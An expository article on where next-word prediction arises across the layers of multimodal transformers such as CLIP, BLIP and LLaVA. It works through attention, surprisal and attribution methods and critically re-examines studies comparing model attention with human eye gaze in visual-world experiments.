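# Locating prediction across the layers of multimodal transformers, and what attention weights can explain

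## What happens between an image, a sentence and the next word

A multimodal transformer is a neural network that processes text together with images or video in a stack of layers, or in several linked stacks. Its output is often text, produced one word at a time, as in chatbots that answer questions about a photograph. Researchers who study how these networks work internally try to find the layer at which an upcoming word can first be read from the network's internal state, and the layers on which that word depends. Some also compare the networks with people. *Attention, not scale, drives human-AI alignment in multimodal language prediction* (Kewenig, Lampinen and colleagues, 2023) reported that attention in the late-intermediate layers of two models overlaps with where people look while they anticipate a word. Judging such a claim requires knowing what a layer does, what an attention weight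 measures, and which stack the layer number refers to.

A classic psychology experiment provides a good example to follow through a model. Altmann and Kamide (1999), in *Incremental interpretation at verbs*, showed 24 people scenes such as a boy with a toy train set, a toy car, a balloon and a birthday cake. On average, people began moving their eyes towards the cake 85 milliseconds before the word "cake" began when they heard "the boy will eat the cake", and 127 milliseconds after it began when they heard "the boy will move the cake". The cake was the only edible thing in the scene, so the verb "eat" was enough to identify it.

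A model might receive a simpler picture of a boy, a cake and a toy train, along with the words "the boy will eat the". If the model gives "cake" a high probability before the word appears in its input, that is prediction-like behaviour. Calling it prediction-like leaves open whether anything resembling human anticipation produces it.

### From picture to vectors

A transformer works on lists of vectors, so an image encoder, usually itself a transformer, has to turn the picture into one. It first cuts the picture into square patches. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020) gives the number of patches as $N = HW/P^2$ for a picture of height $H$ and width $W$ with patches $P$ pixels wide. A picture of 336 by 336 pixels with 14-pixel patches therefore has 24 × 24 = 576 patches. The encoder flattens each patch into a list of pixel values, multiplies it by a learned matrix to get a vector, and passes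 all the vectors through its layers.

In the LLaVA family of models, a small adapter network then converts the encoder's 576 output vectors into visual tokens of the same length as the language model's word vectors. The visual token for a patch of cake is not the vector for the word "cake". Neo, Ong and colleagues (2024) point out in *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models* that these tokens have no meaning when decoded directly through the model's vocabulary.

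A visual token holds information from more than its own patch, because every patch can draw on every other inside the image encoder. The vector at the cake's position may also hold something about the boy's hand. Still, much of the information about an object stays at the object's position. When Neo and colleagues replaced the visual tokens that covered an object and their immediate neighbours (about 33 of the 576, on average) with an average token, LLaVA 1.5 left the object out of its description in 72% of the cases where it had named it before. Replacing a similar number of random tokens had less effect.

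### Inside a layer

For each word, the model simply looks up a vector in a table. (Real models split rarer words into pieces and add markers for things like the start of the user's turn.) The example now has 576 visual tokens and five words, which makes 581 positions. The vector that a layer holds for a position is that position's hidden state.

Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between positions, and a feed-forward part, which works on each position separately. Zhang, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-modal Information Flow in Multimodal Large Language Models*, write the step as

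$$h_i^{l} = h_i^{l-1} + a_i^{l} + f_i^{l}$$

Here $h_i^{l}$ is the hidden state at position $i$ after layer $l$, $a_i^{l}$ is the attention output and $f_i^{l}$ is the feed-forward output. The formula omits some rescaling. Each layer adds its two outputs to the hidden state, so after 20 layers the state is the original word or patch vector plus 40 added vectors, some of which may cancel others. Because the hidden state is a running sum, it makes sense to ask at which layer a piece of information was added.

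The attention output comes from a formula that Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, introduced along with the transformer itself. With the mask written out, it is

$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d_k}} + M\right)V$$

Three learned matrices turn each hidden state into three shorter vectors, a query, a key and a value. The dot product of one position's query with another position's key gives a score for how well they match. Dividing by the square root of the key length $d_k$ keeps the scores from growing with the length of the vectors. The softmax raises $e$ to the power of each score and divides by the total, which gives attention weights that lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1. The output is the sum of the values, each multiplied by its weight.

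$M$ is the causal mask. It adds 0 to the scores of the current and earlier positions and minus infinity to the scores of later positions, so the later positions get a weight of exactly 0. Without the mask, a model in training could copy the next word instead of predicting it.

One row is easy to work out by hand, here with invented numbers. The three positions are, in order, a visual token on the cake, a visual token on the train, and the last word, "the". Each key has four numbers, so $\sqrt{d_k} = 2$, and the query of "the" is (2, 1, 0, 1).

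| Position | Key | Query · key | Divided by 2 | $e$ to that power | Weight | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cake | (2, 0, 1, 0) | 4 | 2 | 7.39 | 0.67 | (3, 0) |
| train | (0, 1, 1, 1) | 2 | 1 | 2.72 | 0.24 | (0, 2) |
| "the" | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.09 | (1, 1) |

The output for "the" is about (2.09, 0.58), which comes mostly from the cake token. In the row for the train token, the mask excludes "the", so the two remaining weights sum to 1. The cake token comes first, so it attends only to itself, with a weight of 1.

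The query of "the" can match the cake only after an earlier layer has added information from "eat" to the hidden state. In the first layer, that state holds little more than the word "the" and its position in the sentence. Depth matters because later layers can use combinations that earlier layers have put together.

If we change only the cake's value, to (0, 0), the weights stay at 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, but the output drops to (0.09, 0.58). The cake now contributes nothing, because each contribution is a weight multiplied by a value.

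Each layer runs this calculation several times in parallel, in units called heads, each with its own matrices. *Where Vision Becomes Text* (2026) lists 36 layers of 32 heads for the open model Qwen3-VL-8B. The last position alone therefore has 1,152 rows of attention weights, and anyone who describes "the model's attention" has selected some of these rows or averaged them.

After the final layer, the model multiplies the hidden state at the last position by a matrix with one row per vocabulary entry. This gives every possible next word a score, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities.

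### Three designs

The evidence about prediction in these models comes from three designs, and image and text meet at different points in each.

CLIP processes images and text separately until the final comparison. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained an image encoder and a text encoder together on 400 million images with their captions. Each encoder produces one vector, and the two are connected only through the cosine similarity of those vectors (1 if they point the same way). Training raises the similarity of matching pairs and lowers that of mismatched ones.

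CLIP has no next-word step, so Kewenig and colleagues got word probabilities from it by applying a softmax to similarity scores over candidate words from the film clips they used. No word reaches CLIP's image encoder, so its attention weights over the picture are the same whether the sentence contains "eat" or "move". These weights may overlap with human gaze, but they cannot reproduce the contrast that Altmann and Kamide found.

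*BLIP* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2022) inserts a cross-attention step between the self-attention and feed-forward parts of each layer in a text transformer. Cross-attention uses the same formula as self-attention, but the queries come from the words while the keys and values come from the image encoder's final output. This step adds one more term to the running sum in each layer, so the hidden state of "the" can take in information from the cake at any depth. Information flows only from the image to the text, because the text layers don't change the image vectors.

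For LLaVA, Liu, Li and colleagues (2023, *Visual Instruction Tuning*) put visual tokens and words into one sequence and ran an ordinary language model over it, with no separate channel for the image. Image and text can interact in any layer, through the same attention that connects words with each other. Order matters because of the causal mask. When the image comes first, as in the experiments of Zhang and colleagues, words can draw on visual tokens but not the reverse. (Liu and colleagues mixed both orders in training.) The visual tokens still change from layer to layer, unlike the image vectors in BLIP.

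A weight of 0.3 on the cake also means different things in BLIP and LLaVA. In BLIP's cross-attention, the weights over the picture always add up to 1, even at a word for which the picture is irrelevant. In LLaVA, the weights over the picture and the words together add up to 1. Visual tokens fill 576 of the 581 positions in the example, so a head that spread its weight evenly would give the picture 99% of the total.

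Newer models complicate the single-sequence design. *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2025) describes a model that merges each 2 × 2 block of image features into one visual token. The model also uses a technique called DeepStack, which takes features from three intermediate levels of the image encoder and adds them to the hidden states of the first three language-model layers. Some image information therefore enters after the language model has started processing its input.

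Its successor, Qwen3.5, departs further from the standard transformer design. According to *Ovis-Embedding* (2026), it has three linear-attention layers for every full-attention layer, so 8 of the 32 layers in the 9-billion-parameter version use full attention. *Just MLPs* (2026) describes how the linear layers of a smaller Qwen3.5 model write visual information into a running memory, which the model uses when processing later words. Those layers have no softmax row like the one above to inspect, so a study of attention weights in such a model covers a quarter of its layers.

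### What "layer 9" refers to

Kewenig and colleagues found the closest match with human gaze at layer 9 of BLIP's cross-attention and at layer 10 of CLIP's image encoder. Although the layer numbers are close, they refer to different stages of processing. By layer 9 in BLIP, the whole image encoder has finished and eight text layers have had access to its output. By layer 10 in CLIP's image encoder, nine layers have processed image patches without any text input.

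Stacks also differ in length. BLIP's text part starts from BERT-base, an older text model with 12 layers.

| Stack | Layers | Layer 9 as a fraction of depth |
|---|---|---|
| BLIP, text part | 12 | 0.75 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B, language model | 28 | 0.32 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7b, language model | 32 | 0.28 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, language model | 36 | 0.25 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13b, language model | 40 | 0.23 |

A finding about "layer 9" in BLIP would correspond, if to anything, to layer 30 in LLaVA-1.5-13b. Relative depth is the better measure for comparing models, but it only helps between stacks that do the same job. Three quarters of the way through an image encoder is still before the first word. (Some papers number the first layer 0 and others 1, which in a 12-layer stack shifts the fraction by 0.08.)

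### Present, used, attended to

"Where does the model predict the cake?" can mean at least three things. The first is where information about the cake is present, meaning that it can be recovered from the hidden states, for example with a small trained classifier (a probe) or by applying the model's final step early (the logit lens). The second is where the model uses that information, meaning that removing or altering it there changes the output. One way to test this is to block attention between chosen positions (attention knockout). The third is where the model attends, which can be read from the attention weights. Each requires different evidence, and the text below covers them separately, starting with attention because the comparison with human gaze is a claim about attention.

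A token can receive a large share of the attention weight without giving the model much useful information. Gupta, Gandhi and Tapaswi (2026), in *Attending to Multimodal Generation One Token at a Time*, averaged the weights over all layers and heads in a LLaVA-type model and found that about 0.3 of the total went to the first token, a placeholder that marks the start of the input and is unlikely to carry useful information. A token can also affect the output without receiving weight directly from the position that predicts the next word. The position of "eat" can take in information about the cake in an early layer, and "the" can take it from "eat" in a later one. That information then reaches the output even though the row for "the" shows no weight on the cake. Partly because of cases like these, researchers have long disputed whether attention weights explain what a model does.

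A model can also hold information that does not affect its answer. Du, Nian and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting DeepStack-Style Vision-Language Models*, studied models that receive the image at the input and again at later layers. They recoloured one object in a photograph from red to blue, either at the input or at the later layers but not both, then asked for its colour. In the original DeepStack model, recolouring the object only at the later layers changed 63% of the answers, and recolouring it only at the input changed 5%. In Qwen3-VL-8B and 32B, the input alone changed 65–74% of the answers, and the later layers alone changed none. The image held a colour for the object at both places in every case, but which one determined the answer depended on the model, and the architecture did not indicate which it would be.

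A model can use information that it mostly does not need. The DeepStack model followed its later entries in a conflict, but with either entry set to zero it still answered at least 76.1% of questions about object attributes correctly, compared with 79.5% with both. Information that has no effect in one test can also matter in another. The later entries of Qwen3-VL-32B changed no answers about photographs, but they could change answers when the input was degraded. In a test with striped shapes, conflicting later features switched 20% of answers when the input was sharp and 81% after Du and colleagues blurred it slightly, although the blur alone caused no errors. A finding that a model ignores some information therefore applies to the kind of picture tested and may not hold for a slightly blurrier one.

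## Choosing a measure of prediction

A researcher has to decide what counts as predicting "cake" before looking for the layer at which the word becomes predictable. The model could give "cake" a high probability, concentrate its probability on fewer possible next words, whichever they are, or connect "eat" with the right part of the picture. A model can do one of these without the others, and not every design allows all three to be measured.

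### Probability, surprisal and entropy

Surprisal is the negative logarithm of the probability that a model gave to the word that actually comes. For word $w_t$ after the earlier words and an image $I$, it is

$$s(w_t) = -\log_2 p(w_t \mid w_1, \dots, w_{t-1}, I)$$

With a base-2 logarithm, surprisal is measured in bits, so a word with probability 1/2 has a surprisal of 1 bit and a word with probability 1/8 has 3. When a model splits a word into pieces, *Is Information Density Uniform when Utterances are Grounded on Perception and Discourse?* (2026) adds up the surprisals of the pieces. It also corrects for the space after the word, which many models treat as part of the next word.

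Probability and surprisal rank words in the same order, but the gaps between words differ. A fall in probability from 0.5 to 0.25 adds one bit of surprisal, and so does a fall from 0.02 to 0.01, although the first fall is 25 times as large. The choice of measure matters when comparing models with people. *Generalized Measures of Anticipation and Responsivity in Online Language Processing* (Giulianelli, Opedal and Cotterell, 2024) tested both measures with two small text-only models on 1,726 words from English novels. Probability better matched how often people supplied the word when asked to continue the text, while surprisal better matched people's ratings of how predictable the word was.

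Neither measure exists until we know which word came next. Entropy does not need that word:

$$H = -\sum_{w} p(w \mid w_1, \dots, w_{t-1}, I)\, \log_2 p(w \mid w_1, \dots, w_{t-1}, I)$$

Entropy is the average surprisal over all possible next words, weighted by their probabilities. Giulianelli and colleagues call such measures anticipatory and surprisal responsive. Both entropy and surprisal can also be computed from probabilities taken from an inner layer. Both concern only the next word, although a model may also hold information about later ones.

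Suppose that only four words can follow "the boy will eat the". The probabilities below are invented.

| Next word | No image | Image, cake recognised | Image, cake mistaken for a sandwich |
|---|---|---|---|
| sandwich | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.8 |
| apple | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| soup | 0.125 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| cake | 0.125 | 0.8 | 0.05 |
| **Surprisal of "cake"** | 3.00 bits | 0.32 bits | 4.32 bits |
| **Entropy** | 1.75 bits | 1.02 bits | 1.02 bits |

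Entropy falls by 0.73 bits in both image columns. A fall in entropy therefore shows only that the image made the model more certain, possibly of the wrong word. Surprisal distinguishes the two cases because it depends on the probability the model gave to the correct word.

Haley, Goldwater and Ponti (2024), in *A Grounded Typology of Word Classes*, use the drop in surprisal as a measure in its own right, which they call groundedness:

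$$\log_2 p(w_t \mid w_{<t}, I) - \log_2 p(w_t \mid w_{<t})$$

Here $w_{<t}$ stands for the earlier words. In the example, "cake" scores 2.68 bits when the model recognises it and −1.32 bits when it does not.

The measure needs a fair text-only comparison. Haley and colleagues could not get one by simply leaving out the image, because the model they used, PaliGemma, did not work properly without one. They therefore trained a copy of it on text alone, using the same captions that the captioning version had been trained on with images. A text model unfamiliar with captions would assign too little probability to caption words, and the benefit of knowing how people write captions would be wrongly attributed to the image.

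The drop in surprisal also depends on the word. A picture lowers the surprisal of "zebra" more than that of "woman", because "zebra" is harder to guess without one. Across 30 languages, images gave information about nearly every class of word, including grammatical ones, although they gave more about nouns than adjectives and more about adjectives than verbs. So a drop in surprisal is not enough to show that the model has found a particular object.

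Psychologists can control how uncertain listeners are about a coming noun by changing how many objects in a picture fit the verb. Ankener, Sekicki and Staudte (2018) did this in *The Influence of Visual Uncertainty on Word Surprisal and Processing Effort*. As *A Rose by Any Other Verb* describes the experiment, people heard the German for "The woman spills now the water" while they saw four objects, some of them spillable. If listeners consider every spillable object equally likely, the entropy is 0 bits with one such object, 1 bit with two and 2 bits with four. The experiment found that expectations set by the scene, visible in people's early looks, predicted how much effort the noun then took. Effort was measured from the pupil because, as *Graded expectations in visually situated comprehension* points out, looks alone give no direct evidence of it.

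### Similarity scores and ratings

CLIP does not predict the next word, so researchers usually compare the image with a list of candidate words instead. *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition* (2023) describes the standard procedure, in which the text encoder processes a phrase such as "An image of a cake" for each candidate and the model selects the phrase most similar to the image. A softmax then turns the similarities into numbers like those Kewenig and colleagues used for their film clips.

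These numbers depend on which words are in the list. If the list has only "cake", with a scaled similarity of 3, and "train", with 1, the softmax gives "cake" a probability of 0.88. Adding "dessert", also at 3, lowers that to 0.47 and raises the surprisal of "cake" from 0.18 to 1.09 bits, though the model and the picture are the same. Results from different lists are therefore not comparable, and a CLIP "surprisal" is not comparable with one from a model that computes probabilities over its whole vocabulary.

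One could also ask a chatbot-style model to rate how predictable a word is, but the rating is a generated answer and need not match the probability the model would give the word. Pictures can also distort such ratings. *Real Images, Worse Judgments* (2026) tested ratings of how concrete words are and how easily they bring an image to mind. Matching photographs could improve the models' ratings of concrete words but move their ratings of abstract words further from human ones. People who rated 500 of the words with and without photographs showed no comparable decline. The study did not test predictability ratings, but it gives reason to check a model's ratings against its probabilities before relying on them.

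### Looks towards an object

Altmann and Kamide measured prediction by where participants looked, without asking them to supply a word. They made 16 scenes, each with two sentences that differed only in the verb. Each participant saw every scene but heard only one of its sentences, and had to judge whether the sentence could apply to the picture. Another 16 sentences mentioned objects missing from the picture, so that the answer was sometimes no. They excluded looks that began before the verb.

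On 54% of trials with "eat", people first looked at the cake before the word "cake" began, compared with 38% of trials with "move". Planning an eye movement takes up to 200 milliseconds, and the first look after "eat" began on average only 228 milliseconds after the verb ended, so the information that guided it must have come from the verb.

The judgement task might have encouraged guessing, so Altmann and Kamide repeated the experiment with 24 new people who had no task. People still looked early more often after "eat" (32% of trials) than after "move" (18%). But their first looks came later than in the first experiment, on average 291 milliseconds after the start of "cake" in the "eat" sentences and 536 milliseconds after it in the "move" sentences. The claim that people look at the cake before they hear the word therefore holds for the average in the first experiment, but only for a minority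 of trials in the second.

The 38% after "move" is high for a verb that fits several objects. When 50 other people completed fragments such as "the boy will move the", they chose the target object about twice as often as any other object. Looks at the cake after "eat" therefore reflect both the verb and the cake's appeal. The difference in looks between the two verbs is the better measure, because the picture is the same for both.

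### Integrated Jacobians

Shankar, von der Malsburg and Padó (2026) applied the same contrast to CLIP in *Off-the-Shelf Language-Vision Encoders Predict Human Gaze Preferences in Visual World Experiments*. Attention in CLIP's image encoder cannot connect "eat" with a place in the picture, so they used Integrated Jacobians, an attribution method that Moeller, Tilli and colleagues (2024) describe for CLIP in *Explaining Caption-Image Interactions in CLIP Models with Second-Order Attributions*.

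For a picture $a$ and a sentence $b$, CLIP computes one similarity, $f(a,b) = g(a)^{\top} h(b)$, where $g$ is the image encoder and $h$ the text encoder. The method divides this number among pairs of words and patches. It starts with two inputs that should carry no information, a black image $r_a$ and a string of padding tokens $r_b$, and computes

$$f(a,b) - f(r_a,b) - f(a,r_b) + f(r_a,r_b)$$

The subtraction removes whatever the picture or the sentence would score against an empty partner. The method then moves from each empty input to the real one in a straight line, usually in 50 steps. At each step it computes the encoder's Jacobian, a table showing how much each output number changes when each input number changes slightly. If $J^a$ and $J^b$ are the averages of these tables, the score for input number $i$ of the picture and $j$ of the sentence is

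$$A_{ij} = (a - r_a)_i \left(\sum_k J^a_{ki}\, J^b_{kj}\right) (b - r_b)_j$$

where $k$ runs over the output numbers that the two encoders share. Adding up the scores that belong to one word and one patch gives a single number for "eat" and a patch of cake. It is positive if the pair raises the similarity and negative if the pair lowers it. All the scores together add up to roughly $f(a,b)$, as long as the empty inputs have similarities near zero.

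The averaging matters because the encoders are not linear. For example, the function $x^2$ rises by 9 between 0 and 3. Its slope at the end is 6, and multiplying that by 3 gives 18, twice the true change. Its average slope is 3, and multiplying that by 3 gives the correct change of 9.

Moeller and colleagues checked the scores on photographs in which people had drawn boxes around objects. For OpenAI's CLIP model, the patch with the highest score for an object's name fell inside the right box in 79.0% of cases, compared with 54.6% for a simpler gradient method. About half of the clear failures came from scenes such as bathrooms and baseball fields, where the same objects usually appear together. Moeller and colleagues advise against assuming that the scores are guaranteed to be faithful explanations.

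### The 1999 experiment on four CLIP models

Shankar and colleagues used 18 pictures supplied by Altmann and Kamide, two more than the 1999 article lists. They encoded each picture with its complete sentence and kept a running total of the word scores from the start of the sentence. They set negative totals to zero, rescaled the rest to add up to 1 (which they call ReLU normalisation), and summed the values of the patches in and around each object. Their measure, target preference, is the target's share minus the average share of the other objects.

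The verb effect in the table is the target preference after a verb like "eat" minus the preference after a verb like "move". "Before the noun" covers the verb and the following "the". The interaction is the change in the verb effect between these two words and the noun.

| Model | Verb effect before the noun | Verb effect at the noun | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI ViT-B/16 | 0.262 (p = 0.011) | −0.007 (p = 0.946) | −0.269 (p = 0.062) |
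| OpenCLIP ViT-B/16 | 0.227 (p = 0.007) | 0.055 (p = 0.497) | −0.171 (p = 0.141) |
| OpenCLIP ViT-L/14, DataComp data | 0.263 (p = 0.010) | 0.115 (p = 0.245) | −0.147 (p = 0.292) |
| OpenCLIP ViT-L/14, DFN data | 0.318 (p = 0.002) | −0.034 (p = 0.732) | −0.352 (p = 0.014) |
| All four together | 0.267 (p < 0.001) | 0.033 (p = 0.576) | −0.235 (p = 0.005) |

The verb "eat" gives the cake a clear advantage before the noun appears, but the advantage almost disappears once "cake" has appeared in both sentences. The result is more surprising for CLIP than it would be for a language model, because CLIP isn't trained to predict the next word.

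The two baselines support it less. One replaces the attributions with visual saliency, a measure of how much each object stands out. Saliency ignores the sentence, so it could not have shown a verb effect. The other uses only CLIP's text encoder and compares the sentence with a written label for each object. This baseline gave a small effect in the same direction (0.007, p = 0.081). Its similarities hardly differ between objects, so Shankar and colleagues compare test statistics instead (1.78 for the baseline and at least 2.63 for the CLIP models). With only 18 items, a p-value of 0.081 is poor evidence that the text encoder lacks the link between verb and object.

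Excluding one model also favours the result. Shankar and colleagues ran a fifth model, an OpenCLIP ViT-B/16 trained on DFN data, and excluded it because it gave the target negative scores from the start of the verb. They say in a footnote that they suspect a technical fault. But the target's score is what they are testing, so the result is better described as holding in four models out of five.

Shankar and colleagues also tried four ways of normalising the scores and chose ReLU because it worked best. Shifting all the scores so that the lowest is zero gave the early verb effect in three of the four models, a softmax gave it in two, and the raw scores gave it in none. They conclude that negative scores are unreliable. But Moeller and colleagues found that scores between an object's name and a different object were negative in 65.6% of cases, and took this as a sign that CLIP penalises mismatches.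 If Moeller and colleagues are right, ReLU discards real information.

The best model failed on two sentences. After "The woman will bathe" it did not favour the baby, which is reasonable, since people often read "bathe" as "bathe herself". After "The chef will slice" it did not favour the fish, and it failed to find the fish even when the sentence named it.

### Association or prediction

A model that had only learned that "eat" and "cake" often occur together would produce the same verb effect, even if it ignored the boy entirely. Shankar and colleagues acknowledge this and add that the human data from 1999 have the same limitation. They suggest that such associations may be the basis of prediction rather than a rival explanation. The difference still matters for locating prediction across layers, because an association between two words could already be present in the vectors that enter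 the first layer, whereas a prediction from the whole sentence requires attention to combine the words first.

*The time-course of prediction in incremental sentence processing* (Kamide, Altmann and Haywood, 2003) describes a way to separate the two in people. In one of its 24 scenes, a man and a girl are at a fairground with a motorbike, a carousel, beer and sweets. Either of them could ride the motorbike or the carousel, but the man is more likely to choose the motorbike. Each of the 64 participants heard one of four sentences with each scene. The table gives the share of trials in which participants looked at the motorbike, averaged with the matching cases for the other three objects.

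| Sentence so far | What favours the motorbike | During the verb | Between the verb and the noun |
|---|---|---|---|
| The man will ride | person and verb | 9% | 10% |
| The girl will ride | verb only | 6% | 7% |
| The man will taste | person only | 6% | 3% |
| The girl will taste | neither | 6% | 3% |

Changing the girl to the man added 3 percentage points to looks at the motorbike after "ride" and nothing after "taste", in both time windows. If listeners had merely added up separate associations, the increase would have been the same with either verb, so they had combined the person with the verb. In the later window the verb also had an effect of its own (7% against 3%), which Kamide and colleagues attribute to people double-checking the other thing one could ride. An association between "ride" and motorbikes would explain that rise equally well, but not the extra looks when the rider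 is a man. The effects are small, and Kamide and colleagues claim only that people make such predictions some of the time.

The same design would work for CLIP, but Shankar and colleagues add up scores from the start of the sentence, so the total for "the man will ride" includes the score for "man". If the model linked motorbikes with both men and riding, the two links would add up even if the model never combined them. The "taste" sentences allow a researcher to subtract the first link, but the subtraction is clean only for raw scores, because ReLU and rescaling can create an interaction of their own. The raw scores, however, showed no verb effect. Shankar and colleagues propose another design, which would show two edible objects, one strongly and one weakly associated with "eat".

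### Whether the noun can change earlier scores

The CLIP result also depends on "cake" not influencing the scores for "eat". Shankar and colleagues encoded each complete sentence only once, and they rely on the causal mask to prevent the noun from affecting the verb. CLIP's text encoder has such a mask, as *Uncovering the Text Embedding in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024) explains, so the vector for "eat" is the same whatever noun follows.

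The attribution score instead measures how the vector for "eat" affects the similarity between the picture and the whole sentence. CLIP takes its sentence vector from the end-of-sentence marker in the last layer (*TuneVLSeg*, 2024), which comes after the noun. Moeller and colleagues compute scores for the second-last hidden layer by default, so there is at least one later attention step in which the marker draws on "eat" and "cake" together.

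A softmax makes the attention weights sum to 1, so the weight on "eat" also depends on how well the other words match. Suppose the marker's match with "eat" is 1 and its match with the noun is 2. Counting only those two words, "eat" gets a weight of 0.27. With a different noun whose match is 0, the same vector for "eat" gets 0.73. The marker's query also contains information about the noun, so the noun can change the matches themselves. The Jacobian for "eat" includes both effects.

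This does not make the verb effect an artefact, because both sentences of a pair end in the same noun, and "cake" alone cannot create a difference between them. It can still enlarge or shrink one, for example if the end marker draws more on "eat" before "cake" than on "move" before "cake". How much this matters in the four models is an open question. A simple test would be to encode "the boy will eat the" as a complete input, with its own end marker, and compute the scores from that, so that the noun could not affect them.

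## Comparing attention with human gaze, layer by layer

An Integrated Jacobian gives each pair of word and patch a single score for the whole encoder. Each layer has its own attention weights, so a researcher with eye-tracking data can check which layer's weights match where people look. Kewenig and colleagues did this with film clips and models from 2021 to 2023, in a study first posted in August 2023 and since revised.

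### The film-clip experiment

The 100 clips come from *The Prestige* and *The Usual Suspects*. Each lasts six seconds and stops just before a target word in the dialogue. Kewenig and colleagues wanted some clips in which the picture helps predict that word and some in which it doesn't. They captioned the frames with CLIP, scored how close the captions came to the target word, and took 25 clips from each end of the ranking for each film. People's later ratings agreed with about three quarters of the resulting "helpful" and "unhelpful" labels. The "helpful" clips are ones in which CLIP could already recognise something relevant, and CLIP was also one of the models tested.

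The participants were 600 people recruited online, in three groups of 200. One group watched the clips with sound, one only heard them, and one watched them in silence. In each trial, participants saw the target word on the screen, then watched or heard the clip and rated its relevance for predicting the word on a slider from 0 to 100. In pilot studies, people had tried to guess the word, but their guesses often matched neither the real word nor the models' top predictions.

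Webcams recorded eye movements in the two groups that saw pictures. The software was typically accurate to within 100 to 150 pixels on a 1,280 × 720 video. BLIP divides each frame into a 24 × 24 grid of patches, each about 53 pixels wide and 30 high, so a recorded gaze position can be off by two or three patches horizontally and three to five vertically. Kewenig and colleagues therefore compared regions of the picture instead of analysing single fixations.

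### From attention weights to a correlation

The comparison for each layer went roughly as follows.

1. Extract the attention weights for every frame. For BLIP's cross-attention these run from words to patches, and Kewenig and colleagues averaged them over the words.
2. Enlarge the grid of weights to the size of the film, and average the heads.
3. Average ten frames at a time, which gives 15 segments of 400 milliseconds per clip. Eye movements lag behind whatever prompts them, and a segment of this length absorbs most of the lag.
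4. Discard all but the strongest weights (apparently the top 15%), because model attention spreads over much more of the picture than human gaze does.
5. Blur the model's map and the human maps. The width of the blur was the one that best separated real human maps from randomly scrambled ones, so this choice did not favour the models.
6. Rescale each map to add up to 1, and compute the Spearman correlation between the model's map and each participant's. Spearman correlation compares the rank order of the pixels and ignores the size of the differences between them.
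7. Compare the average correlation with the human ceiling.

Step 1 averages attention over words, which limits what the result can show about prediction. For "the boy will eat the", the map would average the attention rows of all five words, but only the last row belongs to the position that predicts "cake".

Kewenig and colleagues calculated the human ceiling by correlating each participant's map with those of the 199 others and taking the mean. The ceiling was 0.32 for clips with sound and 0.21 for silent clips. BLIP's cross-attention came closest to human gaze at layer 9, with a correlation of 0.27. CLIP's image encoder came closest at layer 10, with 0.233. The attention inside BLIP's own image encoder, which receives no words, had a correlation of 0.142 with the gaze of the silent group.

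### Recomputing the percentages

The abstract reports that attention explained "up to 70% of the inter-participant variance". Dividing 0.27 by 0.32 gives 84%, and squaring that gives 71%, so the gaze percentages must be squared ratios. For the slider ratings, the same article reports 72% for FLAVA, a model that takes text with or without an image, but this figure is an unsquared ratio.

| Comparison | Correlation | Ceiling | Ratio | Ratio squared | Percentage reported |
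|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP cross-attention and gaze, layer 9 | 0.27 | 0.32 | 84% | 71% | 70% |
| CLIP attention and gaze, layer 10 | 0.233 | 0.32 | 73% | 53% | 52% |
| BLIP image encoder and gaze, silent clips | 0.142 | 0.21 | 68% | 46% | 45% |
| FLAVA and ratings | 0.42 | 0.58 | 72% | 52% | 72% |
| GPT-4 and ratings | 0.40 | 0.58 | 69% | 48% | 68% |

On either scale, BLIP's gaze result is stronger relative to its ceiling than FLAVA's rating result, although the published percentages (70 and 72) are nearly equal.

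A larger problem is that 0.32 is not a true ceiling. Suppose each person's map consists of a part that everyone shares and a part that is individual, and let $\rho$ be the share of the variance that comes from the shared part. Then

$$r(\text{person}, \text{another person}) = \rho, \qquad r(\text{shared part}, \text{person}) = \sqrt{\rho}$$

Two people's gaze maps correlate at only $\rho = 0.32$ because both contain individual noise. A model that reproduced the shared part exactly, without noise of its own, would correlate with each person at $\sqrt{0.32}$, or about 0.57. BLIP's 0.27 is 48% of that limit, or 23% when squared, and CLIP's 0.233 is 41%, or 17% when squared. These percentages are approximate because agreement between people varies from segment to segment, but a model can clearly exceed the average agreement between two people and still be far from a perfect account of where people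 look.

By the same arithmetic, noise in webcam eye tracking makes a model look closer to human. If a better eye tracker raised agreement between people from 0.32 to 0.50, BLIP's correlation would also rise, to about 0.34, but its share of the supposed ceiling would fall from 84% to 67%.

The rating ceiling has a different fault, which is that it is too low for the models. Kewenig and colleagues got a ceiling of 0.58 by correlating each participant's ratings with the mean of the other 199, but they correlated the models with ratings averaged over all participants. An average over 200 people contains very little noise, so a perfect model could correlate with it at more than 0.99. FLAVA's correlation of 0.42 means that it explained about 18% of the variance in the average ratings. For individual ratings of held-out clips, FLAVA explained 7.6% of the variance and GPT-4 6.1%, which they note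 is comparable to what studies of reading times usually achieve. Video still helped both models, raising FLAVA from 28% of the ceiling with text alone to 72%, and GPT-4 from 41% to 68%.

### Why layers 9 and 10?

Kewenig and colleagues had reason to expect the best match in late-intermediate layers. In earlier studies of text models with about 12 layers, such as the smallest GPT-2, layers 9 and 10 best predicted people's brain responses to language. The team suggests that these layers are early enough to keep information about where things are in the picture and deep enough to hold information about what things mean.

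This is plausible for CLIP, because its patches exchange information in every layer and may gradually lose their connection with one place in the image. But it does not fit BLIP, where every text layer uses the same final output of the image encoder, so layer 12 has as much spatial information available as layer 1. If layer 9 is special, the cause must be the words' hidden states or that layer's own matrices.

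They also looked for meaning in the hidden states using representational similarity analysis, which tests whether items that are similar in one system are also similar in another. This avoids having to match a model's numbers directly with human ones. Raters marked what in each of the 1,500 segments helped to predict the target word: objects, actions, people, the setting or emotions. The analysis measures how similar every pair of segments is, once by the raters' marks and once by a layer's vectors, then correlates the two lists of similarities. For example, if raters marked food and people in a birthday party and a dinner, a layer would match their ratings if its vectors for those two segments were similar to each other and unlike its vector for an empty street.

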